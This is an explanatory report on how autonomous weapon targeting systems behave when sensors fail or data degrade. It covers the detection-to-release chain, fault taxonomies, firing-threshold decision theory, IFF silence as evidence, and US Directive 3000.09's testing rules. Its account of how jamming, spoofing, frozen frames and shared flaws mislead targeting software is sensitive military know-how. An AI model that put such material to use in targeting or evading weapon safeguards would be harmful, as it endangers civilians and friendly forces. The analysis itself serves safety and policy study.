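# Verifying fail-safe behaviour in autonomous weapon targeting when sensors fail or data degrade

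## How automated targeting works and how its inputs fail

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets based on its own sensor data. Software uses measurements from radars, cameras and other sensors to estimate what is nearby and where it is heading, and that estimate determines whether the weapon fires. A lost, late or distorted measurement can make the estimate wrong even when every other part of the weapon is working. The weapon may then use force against people or objects its operators did not mean to attack (an unintended engagement) or fail to stop a real threat (a missed engagement). Engineers test for both by deliberately giving such weapons bad data and observing whether they hold fire, defer to an operator or shoot.

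Autonomous weapons appeal to militaries partly because they could be used where data are already poor. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, reports a belief that these weapons would let forces operate where communications are weak or absent and traditional systems may not work. In such places it is hard to reach an operator who might notice a mistake, so safety depends heavily on how the weapon itself responds to a fault.

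### Classes of weapon autonomy

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by the operator's role. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can do the same, but it is designed to let operators end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon has failed. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not.

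People in the field often use looser names. The Congressional Research Service explains that the human is "out of the loop" with a fully autonomous weapon, "on the loop" with a supervised one, and "in the loop" with a semi-autonomous one. The definitions depend mainly on the operator's role and hardly at all on how sophisticated the technology is.

Under the Department of Defense definition, a semi-autonomous weapon's software may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the munition at the end of its flight, so long as the operator chooses the target. The definition also covers homing missiles that find their target only after launch. These rely on tactics to make it likely that only the operator's chosen targets are in the search area when the missile's seeker switches on. The tactics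 depend on a recent and correct target position, and a sensor fault can leave that position wrong or out of date. Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine already carry AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

The classes overlap. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* objects that many existing weapons fit several of the definitions, depending on their operating mode, citing the C-RAM, which shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap. Practice may be moving from one class towards another. A revision of US targeting doctrine, approved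 in April 2026, foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried a Bloomberg report. In the same report, a Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) prefer to analyse each autonomous function separately rather than analyse weapons by class. This is more useful for studying faults, because a tracker that loses its data fails in the same way in all three classes. The class determines whether a person can intervene before the weapon fires, and how many seconds that person has.

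### From contact to shot

The targeting system is the whole chain from the sensors through detection, tracking and identification to the decision to engage. It handles an unknown aircraft approaching an air-defence radar as follows.

The first step is detection. The radar sends out a pulse and times the echo. Radio waves travel at about 300,000 kilometres a second, so an echo that returns after 200 microseconds comes from an object 30 kilometres away (the pulse covers the distance twice). Rain, birds, hills and the receiver's own noise also produce signals, so the software declares a detection only when a signal rises above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more real aircraft but also produces more false alarms. Camera-based systems face the same trade-off. A neural network marks regions of the image that seem to contain an object and scores each one, and the designer chooses the minimum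 score that counts as a detection. Both kinds of detector also need a record of when the sensor took the measurement and where it was pointing. If the recorded time is wrong, the system will misplace a moving object even when the echo is clear.

A single detection is a dot. Tracking joins the dots from successive measurements into a track, a running estimate of one object's position and velocity. In each cycle the tracker predicts where the object should be by now, compares the prediction with the new measurement, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement:

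new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

In the simplest case, the gain K lies between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more the tracker relies on the sensor rather than on its own prediction. The Kalman filter, a standard method that Conn and colleagues list among the techniques behind autonomous functions, calculates K from the estimated uncertainties of the sensor measurement and the prediction. If no detection arrives, the tracker "coasts", which means it assumes the object is still moving as before and reports growing uncertainty. Tracking therefore needs a steady supply of detections. The tracker must also match each detection to the right object, and it can swap two aircraft when their paths cross.

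Identification determines what the object is and whose it is. Speed and height from the track give some evidence, and the shape in a camera image gives more. Friendly military aircraft can also answer a coded radio query, a method called identification friend or foe (IFF). A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since an airliner carries no military codes and a friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder. All of this evidence is attached to the track, so identification needs a track that has stayed on one object throughout. If two tracks swap objects, a "hostile" label ends up on the wrong aircraft.

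The engagement decision depends on whether the identified track falls within limits set by commanders, such as permitted target types, area and time period, and on the weapon's range and what else is nearby. An operator chooses the target at or before this point in a semi-autonomous weapon, while software chooses it in an autonomous one. The decision logic usually works from a short summary (class, confidence, position and velocity) without access to the underlying echoes or pixels, so it cannot account for any uncertainty that earlier stages did not pass on.

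Release is the last stage. The weapon aims at where the target will be when the shot arrives, so it needs the target's current position and velocity from the track. A guided munition must also pick up the same object with its own seeker. An unguided round cannot be recalled once it leaves the barrel.

### Fault, error and failure

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which people mix up in everyday speech. A fault is a defect or disturbance, an error is the wrong internal state it causes, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that results.

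Suppose a weapon relies on a camera on a fixed mast to watch a road, and a vehicle the operators mean to attack drives past at 15 metres a second. The fault is a memory defect that makes the camera repeat the same frame for four seconds. The detector finds the vehicle in the same place in every copy. The tracker predicts that the vehicle has moved on, but each new measurement puts it back where it was, and after a few corrections the tracker's velocity estimate falls towards zero. The error is the resulting stale track, which shows the vehicle standing still when it is already 60 metres down the road. The failure occurs if the weapon fires at the position in the track. This is a missed engagement, and also an unintended one if somebody else has reached that position.

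The repeated frame was more dangerous than a blank feed because measurements kept arriving and were consistent with one another, which kept the tracker's calculated uncertainty low. With no frames, the tracker would have had to predict the target's position without new measurements. Its uncertainty would have grown, and a simple rule could have discarded the track.

Neither step in the chain is inevitable. If the vehicle had been parked, the frozen frame would not have led to a wrong position. A run-time monitor, software that checks during operation whether inputs or outputs can still be trusted, might also have caught the problem in time. Real cameras are noisy, so two live frames almost never match pixel for pixel, and an exact match is a sign that the feed may have frozen. Much of the engineering in this field consists of adding such checks to catch faults before the weapon fires.

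In a larger system the chain repeats, because one component's failure is a fault for the next. Conn and colleagues describe autonomous functions as combining internal parts (code, sensors, algorithms) with external ones (networks, inputs from users), and warn that an error in one part can spread to others in turn. The dependencies are not always direct or linear, they add, which makes it hard to trace a bad outcome to its cause. An investigator trying to explain a shot at an empty road may have to check the gun, the tracker and the detector before finding the fault in a memory chip.

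The Department of Defense uses "failure" more broadly than engineers do. Its directive applies the word to any actual or perceived loss of intended function. The causes it lists range from software coding errors and malfunctions to jamming and human error, and engineers would call most of them faults.

### Three groups of input problem

Engineers use the term "degraded input" for sensor or link data that are missing, corrupted, late or less informative than the designers assumed. The problems fall into three broad groups. Data may be missing, because nothing arrives or because they arrive too late to use. Data may be corrupted, so that they arrive but are wrong. Or a component may partly fail but keep delivering data, with less range, a narrower view or a constant offset. Each type of problem can arise by accident, through weather and surroundings, or through deliberate enemy action.

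| Input problem | Accidental fault | Weather and surroundings | Deliberate interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | A cable breaks and the video stops | Fog hides the target from the camera | Jamming drowns a radio link in noise |
| Corrupted data | A memory defect repeats an old frame | Rain produces echoes that resemble targets | Spoofing supplies a false satellite position |
| Partial failure of a component | Some elements of a radar antenna die | Ice covers part of a lens | A laser blinds part of an image sensor |

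The columns call for different tests. Manufacturers can estimate how often a part breaks by running many copies for a long time, and a tester can then sample faults at roughly that rate. Weather can degrade sensors without breaking any part, and it tends to affect several at once. Fog impairs both a camera and a laser rangefinder, for example, so neither is a dependable backup for the other. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. An enemy chooses when and how to interfere, and changes both after seeing what works, so past frequency is a poor guide to future interference. A test that applies interference at random will make a weapon look more robust than it is.

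### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

Some machines have a safe state, a condition in which they do little harm whatever has gone wrong inside them. A fail-safe design moves into that state when something fails. The classic example is the railway signal. In a common arrangement, a weak electric current runs through the rails and holds a relay closed, and the signal can show green only while the relay stays closed. A train on the track diverts the current, so the relay opens and the signal turns red. A broken wire or a dead power supply also cuts the current, so the signal turns red without anyone having to diagnose the fault. Red is the safe state because a stationary train is seldom a danger to anyone.

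Fail-safe design copes well with absent signals, but a false signal that all is well can defeat it, a problem similar to the frozen frame. At Clapham Junction in London in 1988, a loose wire left over from rewiring work fed current to a relay that should have dropped. As a result, the railway signal did not turn red although a train stood on the line ahead, and 35 people died in the collision that followed.

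An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of the red light, because switching off its controls could cause a crash. Its critical systems must be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a fault, at least until the aircraft has landed. Designers achieve this with several computers, sensors and power supplies that can take over from one another. For example, a fail-operational automatic landing system can complete a landing even if one of its channels fails close to the ground. This redundancy adds weight and cost, and it protects the aircraft only if no single cause can disable all the channels at once.

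A weapon fits neither model neatly, because a defensive gun that holds its fire may let an incoming missile through.

### Verification, validation and the lack of public test data

"Tested" can refer to verification, which means checking whether engineers built the system to its specification, or to validation, which means checking whether the specification was right for the job.

A rule might require a weapon to drop any track that has gone one second without an update. The weapon would pass a verification test that cuts the video feed and times the response. But if the camera freezes and keeps sending the same image, updates still arrive, so the weapon keeps the track and fires 60 metres behind its target. The system meets its specification, but the specification is wrong because it limits the time since the last update rather than the age of the image. Only someone who thinks about how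 cameras really fail, or who watches one fail in realistic use, will find this gap. Neural networks are even harder to specify because no document defines, pixel by pixel, what a truck looks like. A large collection of example images serves as the specification, so any condition missing from the collection is unspecified.

Outsiders can rarely check how well a given weapon does on either question. Armed forces classify most detailed test results because a list of what confuses a weapon is useful to an enemy. Conn and colleagues propose a public database of autonomous functions and their risks, but even they expect developers to keep the fuller record for each system confidential or secret. Unclassified papers can also be hard to get, including the revised targeting doctrine. NDTV notes that the newest edition the public can read is from 2018.

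Most of the information that becomes public is about process. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) calls it a rare look inside. Six of the 10 officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. These answers are useful, but they do not measure how a weapon behaves when its camera freezes.

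Much of the open experimental evidence therefore comes from self-driving vehicles. A car's software also detects objects with cameras and radar, tracks them and acts on the result, and researchers can publish how it behaves when they corrupt its inputs. Findings about detection and tracking apply fairly well to weapons with similar sensors and algorithms. Those about the consequences of errors apply poorly, because a car can usually brake to a stop, it can correct a poor steering command a fraction of a second later, and the people around it seldom try to hide from it or fool it.

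## What fail-safe means when the default is to fire

When the data feeding a warship's defensive gun degrade or fail, holding fire may let a missile through, and firing may bring down one of the ship's own helicopters. Either error can kill people, so the safe state depends on what the gun is there to stop, what else is flying nearby and how much time the crew has to find out more.

Designers have to decide what the weapon does when it lacks information. Under a lethal-action default, the system engages even when information is missing or doubtful, unless something stops it. A single switch can set that default. Phalanx, for example, is a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. The U.S. Navy describes it as the only deployed weapon of its kind that can search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and check for a kill on its own. In automatic mode it does all of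 this unless an operator overrides it, so it fires if the operator does nothing. In manual mode it identifies the threat and recommends firing, but it does not fire until the operator pulls the trigger.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls the need for human approval a natural fail-safe, because a semi-autonomous weapon stops after each task and waits. He measures the danger of the alternatives by their damage potential, which is the harm a malfunctioning system could do before a person corrects it. Damage potential grows with the hazard of the task and with the delay between failure and correction, including the time a supervisor needs to notice the failure and work out what to do. In the worst case, a weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and others of the same type may share the flaw. Scharre accepts that keeping a human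 in the loop can be a military disadvantage. Waiting for approval protects the helicopter, but the disadvantage is severe for the ship's gun because it can't stop a missile that arrives while it waits.

### The exits available to each weapon

A weapon can only fail into a state it can physically reach. Those states differ considerably between a gun on a deck, a missile in flight and a loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive on).

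| Exit | Close-in gun | Missile in flight | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Stops firing, but the ship stays exposed | Impossible, since it cannot wait in the air | Keeps circling while fuel lasts |
| Abort | Ends the burst, but cannot recall rounds already fired | Stops homing, but still has to come down somewhere | Pulls out of the dive if it has enough height |
| Divert | None once a round has left the barrel | Steers to empty ground, if it has a safe point and working navigation | The same, with more time |
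| Self-destruct | Only with special ammunition | Possible, though debris still falls | Possible, though debris still falls |
| Ask an operator | Seconds at most | Needs a data link | Needs a data link, but may have minutes |

If its radar fails completely, the Phalanx gun has no position to aim at, so it cannot engage, whatever its software would otherwise decide. The dangerous faults leave it with a usable track but a wrong or missing identity for the target.

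Brimstone, a British anti-armour missile, cannot stop in flight, but it can be set to destroy itself. According to Think Defence, it has a direct mode, in which the pilot picks the target through a sight, and an indirect mode for targets out of view. In indirect mode, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank, the crew programs the missile before launch to search a "kill box" for vehicles. Recognition software evaluates the radar images from the missile's seeker. A 2006 briefing to the Precision Strike Association lists the settings as a target position, an attack mode, and the points along the flight path where the missile starts searching, stops searching and destroys itself.

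The self-destruct works even if the seeker is dead, because it relies only on the missile's own estimate of how far it has flown. It offers no protection if the seeker mistakes a tractor for a tank, because the missile then attacks the tractor and never reaches its self-destruct point. A navigation error is also dangerous, since it can shift the whole search area onto ground that nobody checked. Crews can fire Brimstones in salvo, and Army Technology reports that the onboard software reduces the chance of two missiles hitting the same vehicle. This spreads the missiles across real targets, but it could also spread them across wrong ones if they all share a recognition error.

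The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, detects the transmissions of air-defence radars and dives on the source. According to most public descriptions, it destroys itself if it finds no radar before its flight ends. Losing the target is ordinary for such a weapon, because a radar crew under attack can switch the radar off. A munition already in its dive can then pull out and circle again, or continue towards the last known position and attack whatever is there now.

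Many drones in Ukraine that steer themselves over the last few hundred metres continue the attack by default if they lose the radio link. Jamming often cuts the link close to the target, and the onboard guidance is there so that the drone can carry on without it. A person has chosen the target, which limits the risk, but that person can no longer call off the attack if a civilian car pulls alongside. If the camera also loses the target, the drone could fly on to the last known point, climb and search again, or crash on open ground. Makers have little reason to publish which option they chose, since an enemy could exploit the information.

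### Deriving the threshold for firing

Decision theory gives a way to match the default to the mission. Let p be the probability that a contact is hostile, given all the available evidence. L_wrong is the loss from shooting at something that is not hostile, and L_miss is the loss from letting a real threat through. Firing is a mistake only if the contact is not hostile, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L_wrong. Holding is a mistake only if the contact is hostile, so its expected loss is p × L_miss. Firing has the lower expected loss when

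(1 − p) × L_wrong < p × L_miss

which rearranges to

p > L_wrong / (L_wrong + L_miss)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If commanders judge a missed threat to be nine times as bad as a wrong shot, the threshold is 0.1, which might suit a gun protecting a crowded ship. If they judge a wrong shot to be nine times as bad as a missed threat, it is 0.9, which might suit a missile searching for a tank near a village.

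Suppose each weapon loses its identification data but keeps a good track. With no evidence left about this contact, p returns to the prior, which is the share of contacts in that setting that are hostile. If the prior is 0.3, the gun fires because 0.3 is above its threshold of 0.1, and the missile holds because 0.3 is below its threshold of 0.9.

The same dropout can therefore reverse both decisions. With good data, p might have been 0.02 for a friendly helicopter, so the gun would have held fire, and 0.97 for a real tank, so the missile would have attacked. After the dropout, the gun fires at the helicopter and the missile does not attack the tank. The missile fails safe in the everyday sense, but the gun does so only under its own decision rule, because it endangers a friendly crew.

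The result also depends on where the prior came from. Under a busy airway in peacetime, perhaps one contact in 10,000 is hostile, so a gun with a threshold of 0.1 would hold fire if it lost its identification data. If a ship sails there from a war zone and nobody updates the prior, the gun will fire on contacts it should leave alone. Sensor checks would not reveal the problem, because every sensor is working.

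The formula assumes that a shot at a real threat always stops it. If it does so only with probability k, the threshold becomes L_wrong / (L_wrong + k × L_miss). Poor tracking data lower k. With the gun's losses and k = 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.1 to about 0.36. This is above the prior of 0.3, so the gun should hold fire, because a shot that will probably miss the missile does not justify the risk to the helicopter.

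The option to query an operator changes the calculation. Suppose L_wrong is 1 and L_miss is 9 for the gun, and assume again that shots always succeed. At p = 0.3, firing has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. If the gun holds fire while it queries an operator who always answers correctly, the only loss comes from an answer that arrives too late to stop a real threat. If the probability of a late answer is q, the expected loss is 0.3 × 9 × q, or 2.7q. Querying is therefore better than firing as long as q is below about 0.26. Even a weapon with a very low firing threshold should query first if it has a good chance of getting an answer in time. Operators also make mistakes, which add to the expected loss from querying and lower the limit on q.

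Many engagement rules contain no probabilities. They may instead specify a minimum speed, a heading towards the ship and the absence of a friendly reply. Such a rule still implies a judgement about the two losses, and using the formula at least requires people to state it.

### When silence counts as evidence

In those examples, the system detected that its data were missing. Software is more dangerous when it treats missing data as information about the target.

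Suppose again that 30% of the aircraft approaching a ship are hostile. The ship sends each one an IFF query. A hostile aircraft gives no valid reply with probability 0.99, and a friendly one fails to reply 2% of the time. Bayes' rule, which combines a prior with new evidence, gives the probability that a silent aircraft is hostile:

p = (0.3 × 0.99) / (0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 0.955

At a threshold of 0.9, the system fires. If transponder faults raise the share of friendly aircraft that stay silent to 20%, the 0.02 in the formula becomes 0.20 and p drops to 0.68. The system should then hold fire, but if its software still uses 0.02, it calculates 0.955 and fires.

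| Situation | Friendly aircraft silent | Hostile aircraft silent | Correct p | p if the software does not account for the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 2% | 99% | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| Frequent transponder faults | 20% | 99% | 0.68 | 0.955 |
| Ship's own IFF equipment dead | 100% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.955 |

Out of 1,000 approaching aircraft, 700 are friendly. The designers expected 14 of those to stay silent and draw fire. With the transponder faults, 140 do. A threshold of 0.9 gives no protection here, although it looks cautious, because the number the system compares with it is wrong.

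The worst case is the bottom row, where the ship's own equipment stops receiving. Silence then carries no information, and p should return to the prior. Software that doesn't check for this would classify every aircraft in range as probably hostile at the same moment. A run-time monitor could use that pattern to detect the failure. If five aircraft that had already identified themselves as friendly all fall silent together, the probability of five independent faults at 2% each is about three in a billion. A broken receiver is far more likely, so the monitor could withdraw the IFF evidence.

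Airliners cause a similar error even when all equipment is working, because they carry no military codes. If one in seven non-hostile aircraft is an airliner and the rest reply as designed, the correct value of p for a silent aircraft is about 0.73. A specification that considered only friendly military aircraft would again put it at 0.955.

Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, argues that machines can be deceived in ways people cannot, partly because they have no general frame of reference for judging faulty data. Human crews have one but do not always use it in time. In 2003, for example, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that had given it no usable IFF reply.

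### The definition of failure in US policy

Under the definition of failure in the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, minimizing the probability and consequences of failure means reducing those of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. It "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". A weapon that never fires would be useless, yet it would pass any safety requirement that counted only unintended engagements.

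The definition sets no figure for "acceptable" and covers missed engagements only through its phrase about mission objectives. It rules out setting the formula's threshold so high that the weapon never fires, but leaves each programme to argue for any lower value, so two programmes could comply with opposite defaults. The directive separately requires a weapon to end an engagement or ask an operator if it cannot keep the engagement within its commander's limits, but a gun that has misidentified its target may not detect any such problem.

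The directive's wording may change soon. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary about the risks a rapid update could pose to American troops and allies. He asked what would offset those risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force.

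### The always/never problem in nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapon designers faced a version of this conflict decades earlier. The political scientist Peter Feaver called it the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they give a valid order, and never to detonate by accident or without one. Measures that serve one goal tend to hurt the other. A coded lock stops a thief, but it also stops a legitimate crew that has not received the code.

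Engineers eased the conflict by making some parts fail in a chosen order. In many US warheads, a "strong link" blocks the arming signal unless it receives a particular pattern that a fire or short circuit is unlikely to produce. A "weak link", a component the warhead needs in order to detonate, is built to fail in a fire before the strong link does. This disables the warhead without any software having to detect the fire. US criteria from 1968 also limit the chance of accidental nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million per accident in abnormal conditions such as a crash or fire.

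The comparison with autonomous weapons holds only in part. Permission to use a nuclear weapon arrives as a deliberate coded message, so the absence of a message can safely be treated as a refusal. An autonomous weapon gets the last part of its permission from sensor data, which the enemy can partly influence. A nuclear force can also accept that some warheads fail to work, because it has others, while a ship under attack may have only one gun in range and a few seconds left. If the ship has other defences, such as decoys or a second gun with its own sensors, L_miss falls and the designers can choose a more cautious default.

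### Whether holding fire should be the rule

One position is that every weapon should hold fire when its data fail. The law of war gives this some support, since under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. A weapon can also hold fire with every sensor dead, whereas a justified shot needs a correct position and a correct identity, and the fault has put one of them in question. Shared flaws are another reason to hold fire. Scharre warns that a software error that makes one weapon fire wrongly may do the same in hundreds of others on the same day, and that the result could be mass fratricide. A shared flaw that makes weapons hold fire, by contrast, does harm only where a real attack is under way.

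Others want the default to depend on the mission, and missile defence is their best case. When a missile is seconds from a ship, holding fire means accepting the hit. An enemy who learns that a gun holds fire whenever its sensor data degrades will jam its sensors while attacking. Hall points out that US forces have for decades had defensive systems that use lethal force autonomously, but he also concludes from their record that they need safeguards against civilian casualties, premature fire and fratricide. The 2023 directive exempts such defences from senior review if an operator supervises them and they engage only equipment, not people, to stop time-critical or saturation attacks.

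US officials have been giving more weight to the risks of waiting. The targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 warns that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV, though it also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that in September 2026 the defense secretary told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use when they approve counter-drone systems. That memo concerns how quickly equipment reaches the troops, not the rules for firing, but the trade-off is similar.

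The jamming argument is weaker than it looks, because an enemy can exploit either default. Jamming IFF helps an attacker get past a gun that holds fire when IFF fails, but if the gun fires instead, the same jamming may lead the defenders to shoot down their own aircraft.

The case for firing by default is stronger against missiles, but for a narrower reason than its supporters usually give. An object skimming the sea towards a ship at twice the speed of sound is almost certainly a missile, whether or not the IFF works. The remaining evidence supports firing on it, and an honest calculation of p would stay high. This does not justify firing at a slower contact at medium height, which could be a helicopter or an airliner. There is also little case for firing through a fault when a loitering munition is hunting a parked vehicle, since a missed target can usually be attacked later. A default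 of lethal action is defensible where the surviving data are enough by themselves to identify the threat and there is no time to ask. Elsewhere, holding fire is the better rule, and a programme that wants an exception should have to support it with figures.

### What a testable requirement must state

The requirement "the weapon shall fail safe" gives a tester nothing to measure. The goals of an older American programme for a small munition that would search for vehicles on its own, summarised on a page hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), include a high probability of reporting targets and a low rate of attacks on false ones. These goals cover both missed targets and false attacks, but the summary gives no figures for "high" or "low". It also matters whether the false-attack rate is per square kilometre or per munition, because the summary sets a search area of 50 square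 kilometres for each munition. At one false attack per 100 square kilometres, a munition that searches its full area has about a 39% chance of meeting at least one false target that it would attack, if such targets are scattered at random.

A single success rate is not enough to judge whether a weapon fails safely. iiab.live's *Brimstone (missile)*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, quotes a British air chief marshal as saying that 98.3% to 98.7% of the Brimstones fired in Libya "did exactly what we expected". The figure doesn't show whether the rest missed their targets, destroyed themselves or hit something else, and these outcomes have very different implications for safety.

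A requirement that a weapon can clearly pass or fail has to name the fault, a time limit, the permitted states and a tolerated rate for each kind of error. For the ship's gun it might read as follows, with invented numbers:

> If the IFF equipment stops receiving replies while the radar continues to track, the system shall, within one second, stop treating a missing reply as evidence that a contact is hostile and alert the operator. The system shall then hold fire or engage only contacts whose speed, height and heading match an incoming missile. During this fault, it shall engage no more than 1 in 10,000 non-hostile contacts and miss no more than 1 in 50 real threats.

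If the requirement names the fault, the tester knows what to inject. "Loss of IFF" would be too vague, because a receiver that goes dead and one that rejects a fifth of valid replies need different checks. The time limit has to be shorter than the interval between a contact's first appearance and the first shot, or the gun can meet the requirement and still fire on bad evidence. Listing the permitted states settles the dispute about defaults before the test, while commanders and lawyers can still take part.

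Both error rates have to apply to the same software with the same settings. Otherwise a contractor could meet the limit on wrong shots with a cautious threshold and the limit on missed threats with an aggressive one, without any single version of the gun passing both. The rates also need an agreed operational profile, meaning the mix of conditions, targets and faults that the weapon will face in use. A gun that wrongly engages 1 in 10,000 non-hostile contacts when most of them are distant airliners may do far worse among helicopters landing on a nearby ship.

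## What military rules require when a weapon's inputs degrade

Published military rules are rarely as detailed as that IFF requirement. They set out what a programme must demonstrate before a weapon enters service, and mostly let the programme choose the faults, time limits and error rates. The best-known example is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, the United States was the first country to publish such a detailed policy on them.

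### The duty to stop or ask

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive comes closest to a fail-safe rule in its limits on engagements. A weapon must complete each engagement within a time, an area and other constraints that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. The 2012 version limited only the time. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, reads the new wording in *Noteworthy* as ruling out weapons with no limits on time or area.

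The duty applies when a weapon cannot keep within its limits, but a weapon can lose good data and still be within all of them. Suppose a loitering munition is allowed to search for targets for 30 minutes inside an area five kilometres across. A clock enforces the time limit even if every sensor fails. The area limit depends on knowing the munition's position, so a false satellite signal can lead the munition out of the area while its navigation shows it inside. If the camera freezes while the munition is inside the area and within its 30 minutes, the munition is still within both limits, so the duty does not apply.

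A programme can close this gap by making data quality one of the constraints, for example by forbidding an attack based on an image more than half a second old. The directive allows such a constraint but does not require one.

If jamming has cut the link to the operator, the weapon cannot request input and can only end the engagement. The directive does not specify what that means for a missile already in flight. The operator's display must also give "transparent feedback on system status". That should reveal a failed radar, but if the system does not detect that an image has frozen, the display will show the sensor as working.

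### The missing clause on lost communications

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive had a more specific rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If communications degraded or failed, such a weapon must not select and engage any target that an authorized operator had not already selected. It could still engage targets the operator had already selected. A tester could check compliance by cutting the link, putting an unselected vehicle in view and watching whether the weapon attacked it.

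The 2023 directive has no such clause. Scharre's line-by-line commentary does not remark on the omission, and neither does Human Rights Watch's review.

Little has changed for weapons designed to act alone. The 2023 directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it has no mode intended to work autonomously. A drone designed to pick new targets when its link drops has such a mode, so senior officials must approve it. They already had to approve any weapon that fell outside the 2012 clause.

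The omission matters more for behaviour that nobody intended. Suppose a drone loses its link and its tracker then jumps from the chosen truck to the one beside it. The drone still counts as semi-autonomous, because its designers intended it to attack only the chosen truck. The 2012 clause covered this case explicitly. Now a tester has to persuade the programme that the general requirement for robustness covers it.

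A target selection can also go out of date while the weapon is on its way. Tan gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The formation was a specific target group, but Tan finds it unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for the individual tanks. The operator's choice no longer matches what is on the ground, even if every sensor is working. If the link to the operator is also down, nobody can renew the selection.

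### Testing and retesting

Section 3 of the 2023 directive requires rigorous verification and validation, followed by realistic developmental and operational testing. These rules apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the military buys them. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and repeatedly test resistance to cyberattack. Under the directive, weapons should also work as anticipated against adaptive enemies who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures", so the tests need to include jamming and false signals.

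It does not list the faults to inject. For AI components, testing must confirm that the AI is robust "according to design requirements". If those requirements omit fog or a frozen frame, a programme can pass this check without testing either. The separate rule that tests be realistic may expose the gap, but only if testers count broken sensors as realistic.

The retesting rules are more precise. They refer to a weapon's operating states and its state transition matrix, which records how the system can move from one state to another. The gun that loses its IFF equipment might have these transitions, before and after a software update:

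| Current state | Possible next states before the update | Possible next states after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Normal search | Engage, IFF lost, hold | Engage, IFF lost, hold |
| IFF lost | Normal search, hold | Normal search, hold, engage fast and low contacts |
| Hold | Normal search | Normal search |

The update adds a path from "IFF lost" to an engagement. The directive requires additional testing of the revised state, and the change to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system. Testing only in normal conditions would miss the new path.

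Retraining a neural network can change a weapon's behaviour without altering the matrix. The gun would have the same states and paths between them, but it might now mistake a helicopter for a missile in heavy rain. Section 3 covers this through a broader rule that any change after initial operational testing needs appropriate verification and testing, though how much is appropriate is a matter of judgement.

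That judgement has become more important since 2012. The earlier directive required a regression test, which reruns earlier checks to see whether an update has broken anything, and full testing of each new or revised state. The 2023 directive calls for the best available methods and for "appropriate and tailored" tests of changed states, as required by the Pentagon's director of operational testing. Scharre welcomes the flexibility because the technology moves fast. There is also a good technical case for it, since testers may learn little about a retrained network from a fixed set of old test images. But the depth of retesting now depends on what the director's office asks for.

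Programmes must also show that they can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour found in service. In wartime this requirement could conflict with the retesting rules. A unit whose drones have begun attacking the wrong vehicles needs a correction within days, but the correction also needs testing.

### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The 2012 directive required testing, training and doctrine to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated and stayed within their limits, whereas the 2023 version requires them to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons will do so. Scharre calls this "a softer requirement". Human Rights Watch counts six uses of the new phrase in the 2023 directive and none in the 2012 one. It also objects that the wording implies a weapon will be robust enough once a programme has carried out the prescribed measures. Michael Horowitz, the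 Pentagon official who led the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense.

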